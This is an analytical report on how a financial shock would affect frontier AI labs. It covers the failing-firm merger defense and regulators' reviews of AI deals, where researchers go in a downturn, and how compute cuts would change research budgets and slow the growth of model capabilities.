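Lower courts have mostly been skeptical of the argument that a company's financial weakness justifies a merger. In 1981 a federal appeals court called it probably the weakest ground of all. Ten years later another appeals court accepted it only for rare cases in which the company has no other way to fix its weakness and would otherwise lose enough market share to undermine the government's case.

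The argument did help T-Mobile buy its rival Sprint in 2020. Several states had sued to stop the merger, but the judge gave weight to evidence that Sprint could not remain a strong national competitor. The Justice Department had also arranged for Dish, a satellite television company, to replace Sprint as the fourth national network. In 2025, Dish's parent company agreed to sell much of the radio spectrum this network needed.

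### How the British and European tests differ

The table compares the main versions of the failing-firm defense. The European column uses the European Commission's draft of April 2026.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The firm will soon be unable to pay its debts | The firm is likely to leave the market, for financial or other reasons | Financial trouble will soon force the firm out, and a temporary cash shortage isn't enough |
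| Recovery without a merger | Bankruptcy reorganisation has little chance of success | Part of the failure test | The firm can't reorganise or find outside funding |
| Other buyers | No reasonable offer from a less harmful buyer | No less harmful buyer for the firm or its assets | No credible, less harmful buyer |
| Fate of the assets | No separate test | No separate test since 2021 | They would leave the market or stop competing, or the buyer would gain the firm's market share anyway |

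The European Commission has accepted the failing-firm defense only three times since the 1993 case that introduced it, according to *Reflections on the European Commission's draft Merger Guidelines* (Shin and Stenimachitis, 2026). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cleared six mergers on this ground between 2024 and mid-2026, after only one in the previous four years. All six involved companies far smaller than a frontier lab.

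The European test of what happens to the assets can produce odd results, as AlixPartners' *The European Commission’s consultation on draft new Merger Guidelines* (2026) points out. If one of only two firms in a market is failing, the survivor will get its customers anyway, so the survivor passes this test and may buy it. In a market of five firms, the failing firm's customers would spread among the other four, so a purchase by one of them could fail the test even though it would leave more competitors. AlixPartners and Compass Lexecon, where Shin and Stenimachitis work, both advise companies on mergers, so they have a commercial interest in more flexible rules.

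The Commission adopted its final guidelines on 7 December 2026 for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). Euronews described the change as a relaxation in its headline, *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). However, one aim of the draft was to tighten the rules for purchases by dominant companies, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* (2026), so a hyperscaler might not benefit much.

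### A lab that cannot pay for its compute

Suppose a frontier lab has good models and revenue of $20 billion a year. It owes $30 billion a year for compute and spends $8 billion on everything else, so it loses $18 billion a year. It has $6 billion in cash left, enough to cover four months of losses. A hyperscaler that also develops frontier models offers $60 billion for the lab.

The hyperscaler needs a defense only if the merger would otherwise be illegal. US authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If five developers have 20% each, the index is 2,000, and a merger between two of them raises it to 2,800. The authorities presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to above 1,800, and this one far exceeds both thresholds. A hyperscaler with no frontier model would have an easier case, though the authorities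 might worry that it would stop renting compute to the lab's rivals.

The lab can probably show that it is about to run out of money, using its bank balances, cash forecasts, board minutes and letters from lenders refusing to lend more. The authorities would also ask why its backers and suppliers would not help. If the hyperscaler is one of those suppliers, it may have caused the crisis by refusing to postpone the lab's bills. The CMA (2020) warned in guidance on failing firms that it was unlikely to accept the defense if the merger itself had contributed to the target's failure.

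Bankruptcy is a bigger obstacle to a rescue merger. In a US reorganisation, a company can drop contracts it can't afford, and its suppliers usually recover only part of what they are owed. If the lab kept just $10 billion a year of compute, its costs would fall to $18 billion and it would make a $2 billion profit. This works only if the remaining compute can serve its customers and its researchers stay.

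Even then, the lab might no longer be able to train frontier models. The authorities could call this a successful reorganisation because the company would survive and keep selling AI. The hyperscaler would reply that the lab had stopped competing in frontier models, which was the competition the authorities wanted to protect. The outcome could depend on whether the judge defined the market as all AI models or only frontier models.

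The search for another buyer is probably the hardest test to pass. A lab's models and software are worth little to anyone who doesn't want to run an AI business, so its liquidation value is low. Suppose that value is $3 billion, a hyperscaler offers $60 billion, and an investment fund offers $5 billion to keep the lab going. Shareholders would much prefer the hyperscaler's offer, but the defense fails because the fund's offer is above liquidation value and would do less harm to competition.

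The fund would also have to cover the lab's losses, so the second and third tests are linked. If bankruptcy cut the lab's compute bill, more buyers could afford to run it. A venture fund bid for Character.AI in its bankruptcy auction, though the company's best researchers had already left.

The best evidence that the lab had no other buyer would be a record of a real sale process, showing whom the lab approached, how much time and information those buyers had, and why they refused. Under the CMA's guidance, a lack of other bids does not by itself prove that no other buyer existed. AlixPartners objects that a struggling company may sensibly skip a full sale process, because it costs money and news of it can scare away customers and staff.

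In a credit crunch, other buyers would be short of money too, which would make the third test easier to pass. But the lab's trouble might be temporary, and under the European draft a temporary shortage of cash isn't enough. If customers had left for good, the lab could more easily show that it was failing, but the hyperscaler would have less reason to buy it.

### How Deliveroo stopped failing

Amazon's investment in the British food-delivery company Deliveroo shows how quickly evidence that a company is failing can change. In May 2019, Amazon agreed to lead a funding round and take a 16% stake. Deliveroo was growing fast but losing money, and like OpenAI, it depended on regular funding from investors. Amazon had closed its own British restaurant-delivery service in 2018, and the CMA worried that it would have less reason to start another once it held a stake in Deliveroo.

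Then the COVID-19 pandemic closed many restaurants, and Deliveroo told the CMA that it would fail without Amazon's money. The CMA's *Provisional findings report* (April 2020) accepted this claim and applied the three tests that Britain used at the time.

Deliveroo met the first condition because it would soon run out of cash. The CMA also concluded that none of the other investment offers available in 2019 would have got it through the pandemic. Deliveroo met the second condition because existing shareholders, new investors and lenders were all unlikely to provide money in time. It met the third because losing Deliveroo would leave just two large competitors, Just Eat and Uber Eats, and the CMA found this would be worse than letting Amazon invest.

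The case for a rescue lasted about ten weeks. Deliveroo's April results were much better than it had forecast at the start of that month, and it had postponed paying some of its bills. The CMA's *Revised provisional findings report* (2020), published in June, concluded that Deliveroo was no longer likely to fail and had time to look for other investors. It also found that, without the Deliveroo stake, Amazon would probably return to restaurant delivery by itself.

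In August, the CMA (2020) approved the investment for a different reason, finding that a 16% stake was too small to reduce competition substantially. It warned that it might investigate again if Amazon sought more control. If Amazon had been buying all of Deliveroo and the CMA had given final approval in April, Deliveroo's recovery would have come too late to prevent the merger.

The case supports giving a struggling lab a limited investment before considering a takeover. But at a valuation of $60 billion, a 16% stake in the hypothetical lab would raise only $9.6 billion, enough to cover about six months of losses.

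Approval could also come too late. Nearly 15 months passed between the Deliveroo agreement and final approval. Amazon caused some of the delay by handing over some documents almost two months late, according to the CMA's *Amazon / Deliveroo merger inquiry* (2020). If OpenAI started with $50 billion and lost $45 billion a year, it would run out of money in less than 15 months.

### Reviews of AI partnerships and acqui-hires

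The CMA has reviewed several AI deals since 2024, and none of the decisions in the table stopped a deal.

| Deal | Date of decision | What the CMA decided |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | This was a merger, but it did not threaten competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British business was too small for a review |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |
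| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it |

The Inflection decision is the most relevant one for acqui-hires. The CMA treated the deal as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company, because the team and its know-how made up part of a business. It approved the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor with few British users. Microsoft could not make the same argument about OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic would also no longer be small enough to escape review. At its third-quarter pace of sales, it would pass the current £100 million threshold if only about 0.2% of its revenue came from Britain.

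US companies must report large mergers to the government in advance, but they generally don't have to report hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence. News reports later revealed that the FTC was looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and that the Justice Department was examining Google's with Character.AI. By then the researchers had moved, and a court can't order them to return to their old employer the way it can undo a takeover by ordering the buyer to sell the company.

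In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares of the labs' revenue, some rights over the labs' decisions, and commitments from the labs to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for labs to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal.

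If a lab owes its largest investor hundreds of billions of dollars for compute, other buyers may not want to rescue it. The investor could then present itself as the only possible buyer, partly because of contracts it negotiated itself.

### The risk of blocking and the risk of allowing

If the authorities block a rescue, the lab may fail anyway. In 2011, the European Commission stopped the Greek airline Aegean from buying its rival Olympic Air because it thought Olympic would probably survive or find another buyer. Olympic kept getting weaker, and in October 2013 the Commission let Aegean buy it on the grounds that it was a failing firm. A lab could decline much faster than an airline, because researchers can leave in weeks and a model soon falls behind its competitors.

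The opposite danger is that a merger during a brief shortage of money permanently removes a competitor. If a lab merged during a one-year credit crunch that it could have survived, it would probably never become independent again, though it might have competed for decades. The Deliveroo case shows how hard it is to judge during a crisis whether a company would survive without a deal, even for a regulator with access to its accounts.

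Governments can also put other interests ahead of competition. During the 2008 financial crisis, Britain's competition regulator warned that Lloyds' purchase of the failing bank HBOS could harm customers. Ministers approved it anyway to protect the financial system. The European Commission later made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches as a condition of state aid, and these became part of a new bank, TSB. Splitting up a merged AI company would be harder if the buyer had already combined the research teams and put the lab's methods into its own models.

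An authority could delay deciding on the merger by letting the hyperscaler lend the lab money or postpone its bills while the lab looked for other investors. This would work best in a credit crunch, when the lab has a sound business and mainly needs time.

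## Where do researchers go in a downturn?

Even if a regulator blocks a merger, a struggling lab's researchers can still leave to join a larger company, start their own or quit AI. If most of them join larger companies, their research can continue, though fewer labs will decide what to research.

### How job seekers reacted to Covid

The most detailed evidence comes from outside AI. In *Flight to Safety*, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2020) studied how Americans looked for startup jobs when Covid-19 hit the economy. They used internal records from AngelList Talent, the largest recruitment site for startups. The records cover about 179,000 users from February 2020 and show what each person searched for, where they applied and which employers replied.

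Startups hire less in a recession, which could be because they want fewer workers or because fewer people want to work for them. To separate the two explanations, the economists compared the same person's searches before and after 13 March 2020, when the US government declared a national emergency. They also compared applications to the same job advertisement before and after that date.

After the emergency began, the same people searched for firms 29% larger on average than before, and were 20% more likely to look for employers with more than 500 staff. They also accepted lower pay and considered more roles and locations. Applications shifted less than searches. The typical applicant applied to firms 8% larger than before, while the strongest applicants, judged by their experience and a quality score from AngelList, applied to firms 14% larger.

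Daily applications per advertisement fell 21% at startups with fewer than 50 employees and did not fall at larger ones. Strong candidates accounted for the entire gap. The small startups invited 45% fewer applicants to talk because they didn't lower their standards. The economists found no such shift in the same weeks of 2019. In the published version, Bernstein, Townsend and Xu (2024) reported that new job seekers did not make up for the loss.

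The site doesn't record who got a job, so the study measures interest better than hiring. The economists argue that an ordinary recession could have a larger effect, because in 2020 confidence recovered unusually fast and the government gave workers a lot of help. But the pandemic also brought dangers that a fall in AI share prices would not.

### Which AI employers are safe?

The average startup receiving applications in the study had 26 employees. Anthropic has about 5,300 and roughly $250 billion in cash, so a researcher worried about a downturn might see it as a safe place to work. The study is a better guide to what would happen at small labs such as Thinking Machines and Reflection AI. It is less clear whether it applies to OpenAI, which is large but has struggled to raise money.

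In 2020 almost every industry was in trouble, so a big employer was the obvious choice for a researcher who wanted a secure job. If only AI were in trouble, a researcher could also look for security outside the field, perhaps at a trading firm that wants the same mathematical skills.

### Shares that lose their value

AI researchers receive much of their pay in shares or rights to shares. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, staff held rights to shares worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is about $44 million per employee, before subtracting the cost of exercising options. At least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more, according to Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (2026).

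About 63% of these rights are options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price. The rest are restricted stock units, which become shares once the employee has stayed long enough. If the share price fell from $83 to $40, a stock unit would still be worth $40, but nobody would use an option to buy at $60. Recent hires usually have the highest fixed prices, so a crash could wipe out their options while early staff remained rich.

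A crash also makes researchers cheaper to poach. During its 2025 hiring spree, Meta compensated recruits for the shares they gave up when they left their old employers, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. If a researcher would lose $20 million of unvested shares by leaving, a rival has to offer at least that much to replace them. If the shares fall by 75%, the minimum drops to $5 million.

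Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% becomes eligible for sale after the company reports its 2026 results. Until then, most of their stock remains exposed to changes in the share price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that the shares opened at $111.50 and fell to $88.30 within days. They recovered to about $105 by the end of November.

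Some people would stay anyway. Dario Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices (quoted in Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). The company also tries to test this in interviews. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). But some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so their answers may not predict what they would do in a crash.

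### Cash, compute and visas

A small lab can't easily solve the problem by offering higher pay. Bernstein and colleagues point out that young companies are especially short of cash in a downturn, and that job seekers value these companies' shares less because the companies are more likely to fail. Google and Meta can offer salaries backed by their other businesses, and shares that employees can sell on the stock market.

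Small labs have trouble keeping people even in a boom. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, lost a co-founder to Meta in late 2025, a few months after its $2 billion funding round. Two more returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, gave several likely reasons, including smaller cash packages, riskier shares and less access to chips. A former OpenAI researcher told them money was the main reason. A fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, left in July, saying the role was affecting her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI.

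Researchers also need compute. Established labs buy so many chips that Nvidia gives them priority, and Google makes its own. New labs, though, have few customers to serve, so they can use most of their chips for research. They would lose this advantage if a credit crunch left them without chips, as happened to Poolside.

Work visas restrict where many foreign researchers in the United States can work. Holders of the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, can work only for employers that have sponsored them. If they lose their job, they generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, obtain another immigration status or leave the country. While a lab is still operating, this rule discourages visa holders there from taking a risk on a new startup. If the lab closes, the 60-day limit favours employers that can hire and file the paperwork quickly, often large companies.

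### From layoffs to bidding wars

Large technology companies were not a refuge for everyone in the last downturn. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft announced about 70,000 job cuts. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online data, found that hiring at 12 big technology companies peaked in 2022 at 63% above its 2019 level. Hiring at early-stage startups peaked at 71% above its 2019 level, and then hiring fell sharply at both.

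Google DeepMind was still attracting researchers in the second quarter of 2023, when it hired about 12 research and advanced-engineering staff for each one who left, according to data from the company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026, after three years of lavish AI funding, it hired only about two. This change would fit the pattern if researchers prefer an incumbent in lean years and take risks elsewhere in a boom. But DeepMind also became less attractive because it restricted publication and moved researchers from open-ended science to Google's commercial models.

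Money for AI also did not run short in the downturn of 2022 and 2023. Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI in the same month that it announced 10,000 job cuts. Meta cut about 21,000 jobs in that period, but by the summer of 2025 some of its offers to AI researchers exceeded $300 million, according to TechSpot's *Silicon Valley's AI boom turns into a battle for brains*. Companies competed for these researchers because they had high expectations for AI, so they would have less reason to bid if a shock came from disappointing AI sales.

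The table shows how well the main labs were attracting and keeping staff. The first column of figures, from SignalFire (2025), covers employees hired over the previous two years. The other two are from Zeki, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies.

| Lab | Recent hires who stayed, 2025 | Researchers hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
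|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast it is hiring, so a high ratio doesn't mean that staff are especially loyal. A lab that hires 1,000 researchers and loses 100 has a ratio of 10. If it then stops hiring, the ratio drops to zero even if no more people leave than before. Anthropic's ratio of 22 partly reflects its rapid growth, so a hiring freeze would lower it at once.

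The retention figures are more useful, but they come from a boom, when rivals were making huge offers. In a downturn fewer people might leave because they would have fewer better offers. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to freeze hiring, the flow from Google to the independent labs would largely stop, even if nobody moved the other way.

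SignalFire found that by mid-2026, the big technology companies were hiring 25% fewer people than in 2019, but only 11% fewer engineers. It also found that machine-learning engineers had become a larger share of engineering since ChatGPT's launch. It thinks many companies are cutting other jobs to pay for AI. In a credit crunch, a company that still believed in AI could likewise keep recruiting researchers while it laid off other staff.

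### Would they start new labs?

A recession may also lead to more startups, because someone who has lost a job, or has little hope of promotion, gives up less by starting a company. Bernstein and colleagues cite research in which rising unemployment preceded an increase in new businesses, but also several studies that found the opposite.

There is some evidence from computer science graduates that a poor job market leads people to start companies. According to SignalFire, big technology companies hired about 65% fewer new graduates in 2026 than in 2019, and top graduates of 2025 were twice as likely to call themselves founders as those of 2022. Some of these founders may actually be unemployed. AI tools have also made it cheaper to build software, so the poor job market isn't the only explanation. SignalFire invests in startups and has an interest in presenting this trend as good news.

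Layoffs have produced at least one serious AI company. Meta's 2023 layoffs included a small team that used AI to study proteins. Former members founded EvolutionaryScale, which announced $142 million of funding the following year. It builds specialised biology models, which cost far less to train than general frontier models.

A frontier lab used to be much cheaper to start. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and raised $124 million in 2021. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, that would cover little more than a day of compute and infrastructure. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in 2026 for his new London lab, Ineffable Intelligence. That would last about ten days at the same rate. This comparison somewhat overstates a new lab's needs, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve customers and a new lab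 has none. Even so, Silver raised his money in a boom, and few founders could raise that much during a funding crunch.

New labs have sometimes got close to the frontier. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman described models from the Chinese startups DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as competitive with those of the leading American labs. A founder with a much cheaper training method might get close too, or might prove the method on small models and then sell it to a richer company. Selling it that way produces new ideas without adding a lasting competitor.

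Researchers could also fund new labs with their own money. If Anthropic's staff had sold a tenth of the shares behind their $232.5 billion of rights, they would have received at most $23 billion before tax. A small part of that could support several new labs for years, if the founders' former colleagues were willing to risk it. But most of this wealth is still in Anthropic's shares, which would probably fall in the same crash that made other investors unwilling to fund them.

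### Fewer labs, most of the same people

If a lab with 100 researchers closed, fewer than 0.5% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data would need new jobs. Several small labs could fail without much effect on the total number of AI researchers if larger companies were hiring. This supports the view that a shock would mainly consolidate AI. Economists have found a similar shift from independent inventors to large firms during the Great Depression.

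Research teams rely on trust and unwritten knowledge, as Axios points out in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), so departures still interrupt projects. A team that moves together probably loses a few months, but the project may end if its members scatter.

Hiring freezes could slow research more than departures do. OpenAI's research staff has grown by about 97% a year. If it only replaced researchers who left, after a year it would have about half as many as it would have had at that rate. The people not hired would include new graduates, whom companies tend to stop hiring first. A freeze would slow research less if AI systems took over more of the work. Axios reports that some researchers already fear this shift will weaken their bargaining power.

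Researchers who join an incumbent may also change what they work on. DeepMind built AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In the year to July 2026, the company moved most of the program's authors to other projects, some related to Google's Gemini models. By August, 13 of the 29 authors had left DeepMind, some of them for Anthropic.

In a boom, researchers can leave an employer whose priorities they dislike. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI less than two years after Google had brought him back from Character.AI. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found a startup called Discovery Loop. If investors stopped funding such startups and the independent labs stopped hiring, researchers with ideas that Google didn't want to pursue would have fewer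 places to try them.

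## What would labs cut, and how much would capability growth slow?

A lab that keeps its researchers also needs chips for their work. If a financial shock leaves it with less compute than it planned for, it must choose between serving current customers and developing its next model. The effect on AI progress depends on that choice and on how much of the shortfall better methods can offset.

### Where a lab's compute goes

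Labs use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments, such as training small models to compare methods, come before the final training run, which produces the model that the lab releases. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a customer's question.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, using figures that OpenAI had shown to investors and that journalists later reported.

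| Use | Spending, 2024 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and other research | about 4.5 | 66% |
| Final training runs of released models | about 0.5 | 7% |
| Inference | 1.8 | 26% |

The cost of the final runs is the least certain figure. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends almost $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and training. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* extended the analysis to the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai and reached the same general conclusion.

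Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports. Research and training therefore made up about 60% of its compute spending, compared with 74% at OpenAI a year earlier.

Both labs have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute cost about one and a half times its revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That revenue covered all of Anthropic's compute, including what it used for research, so losing investors would no longer directly stop that research.

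Anthropic's total compute spending in the first half of 2026 limits how much it could have spent on serving customers, though it doesn't show the actual amount. In 2025, inference cost about 60% of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute, so inference must have taken a smaller share of revenue. If that share was 30%, for example, inference would have cost $4.9 billion and left about $4.1 billion for research.

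### Which use would a lab cut?

A lab saves little by switching off chips it has already agreed to pay for. Anthropic, for example, owes most of its compute bill whether or not it uses the chips. A financial shock would therefore mainly affect the chips a lab had hoped to add.

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. It plans to have 400 units next year, divided in the same way, so research would get 240 and customers 160. Then a credit crunch limits it to 200 units, which is still double what it has now. If it keeps the same division, research gets 120 units, twice as much as now. If it gives customers the planned 160, research gets 40, a third less than now.

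A lab short of cash has a strong financial reason to put customers ahead of research. Customers pay now, while an experiment may take a year to bring in money or may never do so. Customers also want more than the labs can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing only three- to fourfold. The lab could therefore probably sell almost any computing capacity it took away from research.

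But customers may leave if a lab's models fall behind. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks the main reason was that its models had lost ground to OpenAI's. This is modest evidence, because revenue still grew by almost half in three months, and he also mentions a possible summer lull and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data. Still, many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to take over the work of improving AI. If Anthropic believes this, it will protect its research for as long as it can.

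Cancelling the final training run would be a poor way to save compute. In 2024 it would have saved OpenAI about 7% of its compute spending and left the company with no new model to show for its other research. A smaller run is more realistic. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, although its total research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI had found that improving a model in the later stages of training was cheaper, and competition left it little time for a larger run.

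That leaves experiments, which also use the most compute. To cut its total compute by a fifth in 2024 without reducing inference or final training runs, OpenAI would have had to give up 30% of its experiments and other research. It would probably have started with projects with distant or uncertain benefits. A lab can soften the cut by raising prices or limiting free use, because both free up chips without losing much revenue.

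A shock from weak demand could instead free capacity for research. If customers of the lab with 100 units need only 20 instead of 40, research can have 80 instead of 60, for as long as the lab can pay for them. But the lab may not be able to move all its spare capacity to research. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a lab may be unable to switch chips in those partners' data centers to research.

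### When inference is part of research

The distinction between training and inference has become less clear, partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the lab adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. For example, a model might write 100 versions of a program, of which five pass an automatic test, and the lab then trains it to be more likely to write programs like those five. Writing the 100 versions is inference, even though no customer asked for them.

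Labs also use models to write training data and do research. An AI agent might read the results of one experiment, change the code and start another. Anthropic estimated that such research used about 12% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the leading lab in 2027 would use 20% of its compute to generate training data, 5–10% to run AI researchers and another 35% to run experiments.

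Dean and Larsen propose that labs record "internal inference" separately from the inference they sell (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Without that distinction, an outsider who saw inference rise from 40% to 60% of a lab's compute couldn't tell whether the lab had shifted compute from research to serving customers or was using AI to do more of its research.

The overlap between the hardware used for inference and research mostly helps a lab in a credit crunch. The lab can use the same chips to serve customers during busy hours and for reinforcement learning at other times. Newer chips that make agents cheaper to run also make some research cheaper. But AI researchers, unlike human researchers, run on chips that could serve customers, so a lab that sold more of its inference capacity would have fewer AI researchers and could run fewer experiments.

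### How compute affects what models can do

To estimate the effect on progress, researchers need a measure of capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, which it described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. The newsletter Understanding AI lists horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

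From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of what would happen if compute grew more slowly. It has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the training methods. "Effective compute" is A × C, so a lab that doubles its training compute and makes its methods three times as efficient has six times as much of it. The function F turns effective compute into a time horizon.

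The second equation gives how fast methods improve. E is the compute a lab uses for experiments, and λ determines how much progress rises with E. β is positive, so each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If E stayed constant, A would keep rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. To keep methods improving at a steady percentage rate, a lab has to keep multiplying its experimental compute.

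In the long run, the growth rate of A equals λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the two equations reduce to one rule:

growth of time horizon = c × growth of research compute

Here c is a constant, and growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so fourfold growth (two doublings) counts as twice as much as twofold growth. If a lab's compute had grown fourfold a year and now only doubles each year, its growth has halved, and the model predicts that growth in the time horizon will halve too.

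This result assumes that the relationship between effective compute and time horizon stays the same as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The relationship held fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the benefit seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. They estimated that ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, but they do not consider the test decisive.

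The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending plans, as The Information reported them in September 2025. In those plans, OpenAI's compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The forecast assumes that the slower growth continues after 2030. The projected time horizon at 50% reliability then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

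The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that level later, so more of the improvement has to happen in the slow years. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay for a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. But their forecast describes a lasting slowdown, and a credit crunch that ended after two years would cause a much shorter delay.

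The model also assumes that only experimental compute limits the discovery of better methods, so adding researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers and let their number keep growing, halving compute growth reduced growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. They did not add AI researchers, which could matter more.

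Progress has also been less steady than they assumed. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time that labs turned to reinforcement learning, which suggests that a new method can change the relationship between compute and capability.

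### How much do better algorithms contribute?

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gives compute a smaller direct role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that outsiders had usually overestimated the models' training compute. An Anthropic researcher later clarified that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

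Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 1 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A Claude model at Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations would therefore have used only two to ten times as much about two years later. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, the Claude model would have used 16 times as much. The comparison is rough because the models come from different labs, and Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the limit. But it supports Kaplan's claim that better methods accounted for much of the progress.

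A final training run can be a small part of a lab's budget. A run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $140 million if a lab paid $2 an hour for each Nvidia H100 chip and used the chips at 40% of their maximum speed. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure in little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026. Only an extremely severe shock would leave a large lab unable to afford a run of this size.

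*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly better methods across the industry reduce the compute needed to train a model. Most AI tests become too easy within months or years, which makes it hard to compare old models with new ones. The paper uses models that took several of the same tests to put all the models and tests on a single scale. The training compute needed to reach a given score on that scale fell an estimated sixfold a year, so a score that took 600 units of compute one year would take about 100 the next.

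Such estimates remain very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold a year from their own data, but considered anything from about twofold to 37-fold plausible. The definition of an algorithm is also broad. Epoch AI counts better filtering of training data as software progress.

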